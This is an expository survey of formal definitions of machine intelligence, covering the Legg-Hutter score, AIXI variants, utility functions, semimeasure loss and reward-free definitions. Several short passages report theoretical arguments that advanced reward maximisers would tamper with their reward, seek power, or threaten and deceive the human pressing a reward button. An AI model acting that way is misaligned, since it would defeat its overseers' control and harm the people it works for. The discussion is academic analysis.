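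This score depends on how one treats the evidence that Q provides. Suppose half of all greenhouses are good, with a utility of 0.9, and half are poor, with a utility of 0.1, whatever program controls them. A certain program runs in 80% of the good greenhouses and 20% of the poor ones. Evidential decision theory scores a choice by the utility one would expect on learning of it. A greenhouse running this program is 80% likely to be good, so the program's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Causal decision theory scores a choice by its effects, so the program's score is the expected utility of installing it in a greenhouse picked at random, which is 0.5.

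The evidential score credits the program with good conditions that it did not create. The causal score has a different defect, which appears in Newcomb's problem. An agent may take one or both of two boxes, which a predictor has already filled so that agents who take only the first box do better. The causal score is higher for an agent that takes both, because the agent's choice cannot change their contents.

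The article therefore proposes a third version, based on updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies. It compares two estimates of utility made with the same computing time, one using knowledge of Q and the other using only the laws of the world. Knowing Q would add nothing if time were unlimited, because Q could be worked out from those laws, or if there were no time to use the information. The article uses the time limit at which knowing Q helps most. By this measure, an agent is maximally intelligent if no other program would have been better in the sort of world that produces it.

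This version identifies the best agents but does not score the others, and the article does not prove that a best agent exists. It also leaves the fourth and fifth problems unsolved. In a reply to a reader, the author argued that a detailed D makes the choice of reference machine matter less. This is doubtful, because a badly chosen machine could give most of its weight to a world that follows D for exactly t steps and then punishes one particular program.

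### The program and its interpreter

Michael Timothy Bennett has a more general objection to scoring a program separately from the world that runs it. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, compares the idea of intelligent software to René Descartes' theory that mind and body are separate substances. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the hardware that interprets it, and f₃ the environment, including the people who judge the result. Success depends on all three:

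f₃(f₂(f₁))

For example, a program might output 1 whenever the soil is dry. If a 1 opens the valve, the plants thrive, but if someone swaps two wires, the same program kills them. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) concludes that claims about performance based on the program alone are pointless. Both works support this with Leike and Hutter's result that the choice of reference machine can change which agent is best.

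The two cases differ, however, because the reference machine in the Legg-Hutter score sets the weights of the environments and does not connect the agent to the valve. The wiring is part of the environment, and the score includes both wirings as separate environments. Swapping two wires takes only a few bits to describe, so the two environments have fairly similar weights. A program that tests the valve before relying on it does well in both, while one that assumes a particular wiring does well in only one. The score therefore already favours programs that can adapt to different hardware connections, although Leike and Hutter's objection to the weights still stands.

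Bennett's alternative describes the agent, its body and the rest of the world as one set of states. A body limits which facts an agent can represent, and a task specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs. Bennett recommends choosing the "weakest" policy that fits the known examples, meaning the one that constrains behaviour least. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% compared with choosing the simplest policy.

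Bennett presents this as an objective standard, but he argues that weakness is optimal only for a fixed body and on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. The standard therefore depends on that assumption, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Environments that simulate the agent

Another change to the Legg-Hutter score gives the environment access to the agent. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define an extended environment as a rule that computes the next percept from the history and the agent itself:

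next percept = μ(π, history)

Such an environment can simulate the agent in any situation and base the reward on what the agent would have done there. The new score, Υₑₓₜ, uses the same formula as Υ but sums over all computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average, because the rewards would otherwise often look random.

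In one of their environments, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. Pressing it earns a reward of 1, and leaving it alone earns −1. In a room without a button, the agent's reward doesn't depend on its action. The environment instead simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, then gives −1 if it would press and 1 if it would not. Always pressing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pressing earns 0.5.

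Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning methods for 100,000 steps, five times each.

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Always presses (calculated) | −0.5 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Never presses (calculated) | 0.5 |

Every method did worse than an agent that never presses a button. The methods' percepts showed that pressing a button brought a reward, but not why there were penalties in the other rooms.

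The new score can also distinguish two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose two agents always press up, but the second would press down if it found that it had just pressed down. Because it never presses down, the difference never shows in an ordinary environment. An extended environment can simulate the second agent's impossible situation for both agents and reward only one of them. It could also reward a machine for what it would plant in a bed that it never visits, which an ordinary reward signal cannot do. It could detect the ten-step look-up table at once by simulating what the table does at step eleven.

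Alexander and colleagues use such impossible situations to improve existing agents. Their "reality check" makes an agent compare its recorded actions with those it would have taken. If they differ, the agent treats the situation as unreal and repeats its first action from then on. A mismatch never occurs outside a simulation, so the agent's ordinary behaviour stays the same.

They tested the reality check on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They combined CartPole with an environment that penalises the agent whenever it acts differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. A second version instead penalised the agent for acting differently from a copy of itself that learns half as fast. In ten runs of 10,000 rounds each, the reality check significantly improved the results of both DQN and PPO in both versions.

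The improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it first appears. The simulated copy soon meets a history that the real agent would not have produced, so it freezes and repeats one action. This makes the copy easy to predict, and the real agent does better by learning to choose that action. It need not have learned why the environment rewards it. Alexander and colleagues also note that whether the change raises Υₑₓₜ depends on the reference machine.

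Extended environments remove only part of the separation between agent and world. The environment can react to the agent's policy, but it still cannot damage the agent.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter studied a direct repair to AIXI itself. AIXI predicts percepts and treats its own actions as given. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as one sequence and expects the same laws to produce both. Each hypothesis νᵢ then has a weight proportional to

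wᵢ · νᵢ(history, next action)

where wᵢ is its prior weight. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's actions well therefore gains weight as a theory of the environment too. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory.

Many researchers assumed that this simple repair would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no proof that it would. They looked at an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action. Under AIXI's ordinary mixture, the probability of a run of correct rewards never falls below some fixed positive number, however long the run. They proved that under the joint mixture, this probability tends to zero for some sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's model can therefore fail to learn even this obvious rule.

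They also found that a small change prevents this failure. The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned because a program may stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 lets the model eventually learn to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

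The negative result depends on a worst-case sequence of actions, which joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case because the agent's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes guarantees about those choices hard to find. So they do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With this oracle, computing the agent's behavior is no harder than computing the worlds it considers, so the agent can be one of its own hypotheses. An algorithm can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth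 and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks one step ahead and relies on predictions of its later actions. Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI assumes the agent and the environment are independent, so its actions give it no evidence about the world.

### Worlds with other agents

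An agent's actions can be evidence about the world if the world contains agents like it. Other agents also react to what it does, and a recent criticism of the Legg-Hutter approach is based on this. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one example of a "solipsistic" approach to AI. They say this approach assumes that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy, that the environment stays the same after training, and that other agents are only objects to predict.

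Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing AI systems that reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to secure more tables for its own users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every AI system meets its own objective, but hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. They call such optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster others change the behaviour that produced it.

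Genewein and colleagues reply that the set of all computable tasks includes changing worlds and every computable cooperative task, so maximising the Legg-Hutter score does not, in principle, produce a solipsistic superintelligence. They accept that avoiding one is an important problem in practice, because today's tests consist mostly of static tasks. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers.

The reply succeeds against the first two assumptions. A restaurant that starts to overbook after it notices phantom bookings is a computable environment whose response depends on the history. An agent that ignored such responses would lose reward and score lower. But an ordinary environment cannot respond to a policy before the agent acts on it, whereas a rival who had read the agent's program could. The set also excludes worlds that contain another AIXI, because those worlds are not computable.

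Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons why better prediction would not be enough. People and institutions may respond to the prediction itself, in situations without precedent, and even a perfect forecast would not give people a legitimate way to challenge decisions that affect them. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements, including through competition. The Legg-Hutter score counts only one agent's reward, so an agent that takes 90% of a shared harvest can outscore one that takes half. The score can still measure ability, but a high score is not evidence of cooperation in their sense. They propose tests in which the other participants adapt to the system being tested, so that the result describes the whole group.

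*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent instead. Hutter is a co-author, and Genewein and colleagues cite the work as an answer to AIXI's inability to consider itself or other AIXIs as part of the world. Its agents form beliefs over hypotheses about whole universes, each describing the agent and its environment together. One such hypothesis could include a computer that outputs only "do nothing" once it gets wet. An agent that predicted its later actions from this hypothesis would expect the mister to stop it from working.

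The main results concern agents that resemble each other. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own always defects, because if it expects the other to cooperate with probability q, its expected payoff is 0.2 + 0.8q from defecting and only 0.6q from cooperating.

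An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. If the twin makes the same choice with probability p, whether the agent cooperates or defects, then cooperating is worth 0.6p and defecting is worth 0.2p + (1 − p). The agent therefore cooperates if p is above about 0.71.

The universal prior favours this kind of reasoning because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If two unrelated agents each take 10,000 bits to describe, describing both takes about 20,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes only slightly more than 10,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

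These agents can learn to predict each other only if each gives some weight to the universe they actually share. This is hard to arrange because if one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, and the other agent's hypotheses may not include this new policy. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by constructing a predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor. They prove that this predictor, which is an alternative to reflective oracles, exists.

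They also prove that their agents end up close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs. The agents' predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only about what actually happens. An agent that always defects may therefore never learn that its twin would have cooperated if the agent had too, just as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never learns what other policies would have earned.

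## Replacing reward with a utility function

Orseau and Ring removed the reward signal and the separation between agent and world at the same time. Wyeth and Hutter change only the goal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they keep AIXI's beliefs and its way of planning, but let it maximise a utility function u that assigns a number to each whole history of actions and percepts. The value of a policy π is then

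V(π) = E(u(h))

where the average runs over the histories h that π might produce under AIXI's universal prior. The original AIXI is the case in which u(h) is the discounted sum of the rewards in h. For other choices of u, the environment need not send any rewards.

### Reasons for the change

One reason Wyeth and Hutter give for replacing reward is Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that an advanced reward maximiser would tamper with its reward. AIXI would arguably seek power at its makers' expense whatever rewards they chose, so Wyeth and Hutter want a wider class of agents whose final goals a user can specify. They add that frontier AI systems now learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important part.

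Anja Heinisch had made a similar proposal in *Universal agents and utility functions*. If AIXI receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, it can threaten Bob, deceive him or get someone else to replace him. A utility function could instead refer to what Bob wanted the button to encourage. Heinisch concedes that a utility function is strictly harder to specify than a reward, because the designer has to write all of it down in advance.

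Over a fixed number of steps, a reward that depends on the history can already express any utility function of this kind. But a reward maximiser has to discover its goal from its percepts, while a utility maximiser has its goal from the start.

Like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, the new agent can still fool itself if u depends only on what it perceives. Alex Mennen pointed this out in 2012 in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. The function could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any form of tampering it missed. Mennen therefore makes utility depend on the agent's actions and the program that runs the world, instead of on percepts. In the greenhouse, the function would run the program, find the plants in it and check their health.

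This works only if the program contains plants. Cole Wyeth's essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* notes that a good hypothesis may leave out whatever the agent does not perceive. A program that predicts the camera's pictures perfectly might calculate the plants only when the camera points at them.

A utility function stored in a computer can also change. A reader of Heinisch's article gave an example in which an agent chooses A or B twice. Its utility function gives 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB, but after the first choice something swaps the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignores the coming change starts with A, then chooses B under the new function and ends with −1 under the original one. If it had started with B, it would have chosen B again and ended with 1. To work this out in advance, the agent has to judge outcomes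 by its present function while predicting that its later choices will follow a different one.

### What is a history worth if it stops?

A general utility function raises a difficulty that is easy to miss when an agent sums rewards. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may produce ten percepts and then halt or run forever without producing another. No general procedure can identify all such programs, so AIXI cannot exclude them. If a history stops after ten percepts, a reward maximiser can still add up the ten rewards, but a utility function defined only on infinite histories does not assign it a value.

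The probability that goes missing is called the semimeasure loss. For a hypothesis ν, a history h and a next action a, it is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e. (A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than 1.) Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.6 to a good harvest, with a utility of 1, and 0.3 to a poor harvest, with a utility of 0.4. The loss is 0.1, and the expected utility is

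0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (the worth of a history that stops here)

The first two terms add up to 0.72. The total is 0.72 if the designer values a stopped history at 0, and 0.77 if the designer values it at 0.5.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent acts only in response to percepts, so if no percept arrives it can never act again. They prove that a reward maximiser behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a state that gives 0 reward for ever. The agent doesn't need a programmed concept of death to behave this way.

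Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the loss as ignorance instead. The history continues, but the hypothesis no longer assigns probabilities to what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death. Wyeth's essay argues that either can occur without the other. Programs tend to stop at points that are simple to describe, and many such points have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also predict that its hardware will be destroyed without predicting that the history will end. It would expect to keep receiving percepts, perhaps blank ones, but would expect its actions to have no further effect.

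### The perilous environment

The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

If a history that stops earns nothing further, an agent that always chooses action 2 receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. This policy is worth

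2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The agent therefore prefers action 1.

One could instead ignore the lost probability and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This adjustment, called Solomonoff normalisation, also improved the predictions of joint AIXI. After action 2, the only percept with any probability is a reward of 2, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 1. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, and the agent prefers it.

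Neither answer is always right. If action 2 pulls a lever that destroys the machine half the time, rescaling is a fatal mistake. But if the missing half comes only from a gap in the hypothesis, treating it as death makes the agent avoid a lever that may be harmless.

### Expecting the worst

One can interpret the lost probability as ignorance and still take it into account. In the harvest example, one could assign the missing 0.1 to a good harvest, a poor one or a ruined one with a utility of 0, or divide it among them. Each choice gives an ordinary probability distribution, and the set of all these distributions is called a credal set. The expected utilities under these distributions range from 0.72 to 0.82.

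An agent then needs a rule for choosing actions when it has a set of probability distributions. The usual rule, as Kosoy explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is to maximise the lowest expected utility in the set, as if an adversary had chosen the distribution. Wyeth borrows the name Murphy for this adversary. Whenever a hypothesis leaves some probability unassigned after a given history, Murphy assigns it to the worst continuation of that history.

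The resulting number is the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For utilities that are never negative, its definition is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards

The formula integrates, over all levels b, the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to outcomes worth at least b. In the harvest example, this probability is 0.9 for levels up to 0.4 and 0.6 for levels from 0.4 to 1. The integral is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the credal set.

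In the perilous environment, the result depends on which rewards count as possible. If 0 is possible, Murphy follows every stop with zeros, and action 2 is worth 2/3 again. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent is sure of a total of 1, and each reward of 2 adds an extra 1. These extras are worth 1/3 in total, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3.

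| Treatment of the lost probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |

The agent's choice depends on whether 0 is listed as a possible reward, which is awkward because this environment never gives a reward of 0. But the worst case does depend on which rewards are possible, and a designer who uses this rule has to specify them.

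Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value whenever the possible rewards include 0 and no negative numbers. The original AIXI therefore behaves the same whether we interpret it as expecting to die or as being ignorant and expecting the worst.

Wyeth does not think ignorance justifies pessimism and sees "no obvious philosophical reason" for it. He has some sympathy for rescaling because the rescaled universal prior can learn to predict selected bits of a partly adversarial sequence, which the original fails to do. A reader replied that an agent cannot optimise what it is ignorant about, so it should expect worse results there than where it has control.

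Wyeth also gives a technical argument for pessimism. The universal prior gives substantial weight to short programs, and some of these behave normally until a simple history occurs, then always produce the worst percepts. The argument assumes that a program can calculate how bad each continuation is, regardless of the agent's actions. But other short programs switch to the best percepts, so the argument supports weighing the worst case against the best at least as well as it supports pure pessimism.

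### Agents that prefer death

If death is worth 0, whether an agent seeks or avoids it depends on the sign of its rewards. Suppose the greenhouse machine receives a reward of 0.9 per day, with daily weights that add up to 1, and one lever ends the history at once. Working is worth 0.9 and pulling the lever is worth 0, so the machine works. If the owner subtracts 1 from every reward, working is worth −0.1 and pulling the lever is still worth 0, so the machine pulls it. If the history could never end, the subtraction would lower every policy's value by 1 and change no decisions.

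Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

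AIXI does not know its environment, and it can never learn from its own death. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about action 2 and regards them as equally likely. Under the first, the action ends the history half the time. Under the second, the action is safe and always gives a reward of 2. Each time AIXI survives the action, the odds in favour of the second hypothesis double, so after ten survivals they are 1,024 to 1. AIXI then values action 2 at almost 2 and keeps choosing it, even if the action actually ends the history half the time.

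Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that other actions would kill it. If it never jumps off a cliff, it never sees evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal.

### Which utility functions work

The new agent needs a best policy to follow, but some utility functions do not have one. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing for later presses. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. Mennen used the same utilities in 2012. His fallback is for the agent to choose a policy at the start whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the limit, then follow it forever.

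Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. For any margin, there must be a step after which nothing that happens can change the utility by that margin or more. The utility function in the button example is not continuous because, however long the agent has waited, pressing soon gives almost 1 and never pressing gives 0. They prove that every continuous utility function has an optimal policy.

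A continuous utility function cannot express the goal that a greenhouse should never permanently stop producing tomatoes. It also cannot express strict priorities or limits on average water use, because the agent still maximises the expected value of a single number. Replacing reward with such a function therefore captures few of the goals that rewards cannot express.

The second result is that, under the worst-case reading, a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the true values, although no program can calculate these values exactly. This requires that a program can also approximate the utility function from below in the same way. For example, after a long simulation, a program might have found percepts with a total probability of 0.85. It treats the remaining 0.15 as the worst possible outcome. If more computing turns some of that 0.15 into definite predictions, the estimate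 can only stay the same or rise.

This argument fails if stopping is better than the worst continuation. With rewards between −1 and 0, a history that stops avoids all further losses. The program might first count the missing 0.15 as a stop and then lower its estimate when it discovers that it leads to more negative rewards. Under the death reading, utilities of this kind cannot in general be written as a Choquet integral, and a program may be unable to approach their values from below. The designer therefore has to choose between the freedom to assign any value to death and the guarantee that a program can approach the utility's value from below.

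The guarantee does not make the agent computable. Leike and Hutter had already shown how to approximate AIXI using a weaker property, so Wyeth and Hutter do not claim a direct improvement there. Rising lower bounds do help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, converges.

### A new agent or a new measure?

Wyeth and Hutter define an agent and do not propose a measure of intelligence, but one is easy to derive by fixing u and scoring every policy by V(π). The generalised AIXI then ranks highest. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* notes that the Legg-Hutter formula accommodates general utility functions as easily as rewards.

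With one fixed u, this is a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose u is the weighted share of steps at which the agent presses the down button. This function is continuous, but an agent that always presses down gets the highest score. The Legg-Hutter score avoids this problem because its environments reward many different things.

Under the worst-case reading, Υ already covers these goals too. Let the guaranteed utility of a history be the lowest utility it could still end with. As the history grows, this number can rise but never fall. An environment could give each rise as a reward. For a continuous u, the rewards would add up to the final utility minus the utility guaranteed at the start, and a history that stopped would keep the utility guaranteed by that point. After rescaling, these rewards satisfy Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on total reward. If u is computable, Legg and Hutter's sum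 over environments therefore includes environments that give these rewards.

How one interprets a stop matters more for Alexander and Hutter's symmetric score, if its environments can stop. The score stays symmetric if a stop counts as 0, because reversing the sign of 0 changes nothing. It loses its symmetry if the rewards missing after the stop are replaced with the worst possible reward, because reversing the signs turns the worst reward into the best.

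### Averaging over utility functions

An earlier proposal on LessWrong, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, aimed directly at a measure. It suggests restating Legg and Hutter's formula in terms of utility functions, so that one could measure an agent's intelligence without knowing what the agent wants. The score might be an average over utility functions, with simpler ones counting for more. The proposal has no formula, but the natural one is

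S(π) = Σ w(u) · V(π, u)

where V(π, u) is the expected utility of π according to u, and w(u) is proportional to 2^(−K(u)), with the weights adding up to 1.

This average does not do what the proposal wants. Expected values add up, so the average of the scores equals the score for one average utility function:

S(π) = V(π, ū), where ū = Σ w(u) · u

The measure therefore still rates every agent by a single fixed goal, and that goal may not distinguish between agents. Every u with values between 0 and 1 has an opposite, 1 − u, which takes only a few more bits to describe. If each function has the same weight as its opposite, ū is 1/2 for every history, and every agent scores 1/2. If the weights differ slightly, the ranking depends on small differences in program length, which depend on the reference machine.

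The reward signal in the Legg-Hutter score gives the agent evidence about which goal it faces. If the tester removes the signal but still averages over goals, the agent has to act the same way for every goal.

The weights could instead favour some goals over their opposites. A reader of the proposal pointed to Goertzel, whose measure depends on a chosen prior distribution over goals as well as environments. Such a prior could give the goal of healthy plants much more weight than the goal of dead ones. But if the agent still does not know which goal applies, the score measures how well it serves the average of the chosen goals. A capable machine that makes paper clips would score low unless the prior gave paper clips enough weight.

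A tester could also give each agent a written description of its utility function before the test. This would restore the variety of goals, but Legg and Hutter rejected explanations in words because understanding them would be too hard for simple agents. An agent with a goal of its own could ignore the description, just as the reward-avoider refuses to earn reward.

To credit such an agent, the weights have to depend on its behaviour. Laurent Orseau and colleagues took a step towards this in 2018. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, they started with a Solomonoff prior over utility functions and assumed that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes acts at random. They then updated that prior using the system's observed behaviour.

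Suppose the only candidate goals are seeking reward and avoiding it, and that in the model an agent picks the better of two buttons for its goal 95% of the time. Once the agent knows which button gives reward, each press of the other button multiplies the odds in favour of avoidance by 19. Three such presses turn equal odds into 6,859 to 1. If the tester then scores the avoider almost entirely by its own goal, its average score in the two-button example rises from 1/4 to about 3/4, the same as the reward-seeker's.

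But if the candidates also include the goal of pressing down, the jammed machine soon appears to have this goal. It achieves it perfectly, so its score approaches 1 and it outranks both capable agents. A measure that infers the goal must therefore also account for how hard the goal is to achieve, as Kosoy's definition does.

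## Definitions that do without reward

A measure that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour still needs a utility function for every goal it considers. Some writers have tried to define intelligence without a reward signal or a given utility function, using accurate prediction, convincing imitation, human abilities or influence over the future instead.

### Four requirements and six rivals

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and AI systems. Chen judges definitions by standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". Carnap held that nobody can prove such a definition right or wrong, because the everyday word has no exact meaning. A definition can only be more or less satisfactory, and Carnap set four requirements for it to meet.

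| Requirement | What it asks | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The definition fits most cases in which people already use the word | Intelligence as speed over 100 metres |
| Exactness | Its terms are precise and mean the same for people and machines | Intelligence as good use of "memory", which engineers can add to a computer but not to a person |
| Fruitfulness | It leads to laws and workable tests, and the results match performance elsewhere | Intelligence as the total electrical activity of the brain |
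| Simplicity | It is as simple as the other three requirements allow | Intelligence as a weighted average of many subtests |

The first two roughly match "valid" and "formal" on Legg and Hutter's 2007 list. Similarity need not be perfect. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept of fish was more useful to them.

Chen then judges six existing definitions.

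| Intelligence is | In its favour | Chen's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Exact and easy to test | It leaves out infants and animals, and a program can specialise in the tests |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how developers test AI | Nobody can say exactly what "complex" means |
| Maximising reward | Simple | It favours greed, and people differ in how much they want a given reward |
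| Adapting to environments | Popular with experts | It is too broad, since bacteria adapt too |
| Learning efficiently | Easy to test | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
| Predicting accurately | Easy to test, and it explains planning | A weather forecasting system would count as intelligent |

Chen discusses Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's under adaptation, and Chollet's under learning. In a survey that Chen cites, 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight definitions.

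Some of Chen's objections do not apply to the formulas. Chen argues that a reward-based definition favours a child who eats one marshmallow now over a child who waits and gets more. That is true only if the tester scores each step separately. Legg and Hutter add up the rewards of the whole interaction, so the patient child scores higher. Chen also says that learning efficiency assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge and experience against the learner. Chen's sounder objection is that a child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

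### Predicting and benefiting

Chen proposes defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction can be spontaneous, as when someone plans a route across a city, or reactive, as when someone dodges a truck. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability". It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. For example, two people may foresee a large olive harvest equally well, but the one who reserves the olive presses early and makes a fortune by renting them out benefits more than the one who waits for oil to become cheap.

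The reward-avoider does well by this definition. In the two-button example, it can predict the result of every press after the first, just as the reward-seeker can. Chen lets each subject judge outcomes by its own values, so the avoider benefits as much as the reward-seeker. The machine with the jammed button makes no predictions, so it cannot benefit from any.

The definition has no formula, so it does not determine whether an excellent forecaster who gains little is more intelligent than a poor forecaster who gains a lot. It also ignores how hard a goal is. For example, a machine whose only goal is to keep a lamp lit can predict perfectly and fully achieve its goal just by knowing what the switch does.

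Chen argues that problem-solving cannot define intelligence, because a person sitting inside a strong, fast and precise robot can solve more problems than before but has the same mind. This objection is also a problem for Chen's own definition, because the robot gives the person more possible actions, and so more ways to benefit from the same predictions.

The proposed test in effect brings back a reward chosen by the tester. To compare a person with a laundry robot, Chen would put both in a simulated world, ask them when to hang out the washing, and measure how wet the clothes are at the end. Because the test rewards dryness, a robot that wanted wet clothes would fail, however well it predicted the rain.

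Chen concludes that today's widely used commercial AI agents do not count as intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration and planning.

### Making more things of the same kind

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) starts from systems that generate pictures and videos. Such systems often have no clear environment, goal or reward, so Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply to them. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate further examples of it. The similarity between examples can be abstract, so a system given a horse as an example of transport may answer with a car.

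The formal version uses judges. Let S be the given examples and Ŝ the items that the system generates from them. A judge f gives every item a mark from 0 to 1, and a scoring rule σ, such as the average, turns a set of marks into one number. For a chosen set of judges F, the gap is

Δ(S, Ŝ) = sup | σ(marks f gives to S) − σ(marks f gives to Ŝ) |

where "sup" picks out the largest difference that any judge in F finds. The system is ε-intelligent with respect to the concept if Δ is at most ε. Suppose one judge's average mark is 0.90 for genuine drawings and 0.85 for imitations, while a stricter judge's averages are 0.90 and 0.70. Δ is then 0.20, so the system is 0.2-intelligent but not 0.1-intelligent.

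The paper-clip machine, which gets no reward in an environment that rewards only staples, can do very well on this measure. Given a few paper clips, it can make more that no judge can tell from the originals. But a press that stamps out copies of a single clip does equally well, and the measure gives the paper-clip machine no credit for designing its own tools or securing its own wire.

Exact copying always gives a perfect result, Δ = 0, because a judge marks items one at a time and has to give a copy the same mark as the original. Ng accepts that a system may qualify by memorising, and that a language model that can no longer learn may still be intelligent. The framework treats learning as a change in Δ over time.

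The measure can also penalise a system for doing better than its examples. If the given chess games earn an average mark of 0.6, a program whose games earn 0.9 has the same gap, 0.3, as one whose games earn 0.3. Ng also notes that judges cannot verify a performance more finely than their own margin of error allows.

### Does imitation include the Legg-Hutter score?

Ng presents the Turing test and the C-Test as special cases of this definition and calls Legg-Hutter intelligence a "facet" of it. In the Legg-Hutter case, the concept is the behaviour that maximises expected reward in a particular environment, and the judge is the reward signal.

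For one environment μ, this works. Treat policies as the items, let the judge mark each policy by its value V(π, μ), and let the given example be a best policy π*. Then

Δ = V(π*, μ) − V(π, μ)

so the policy with the smaller gap is the one with the higher value.

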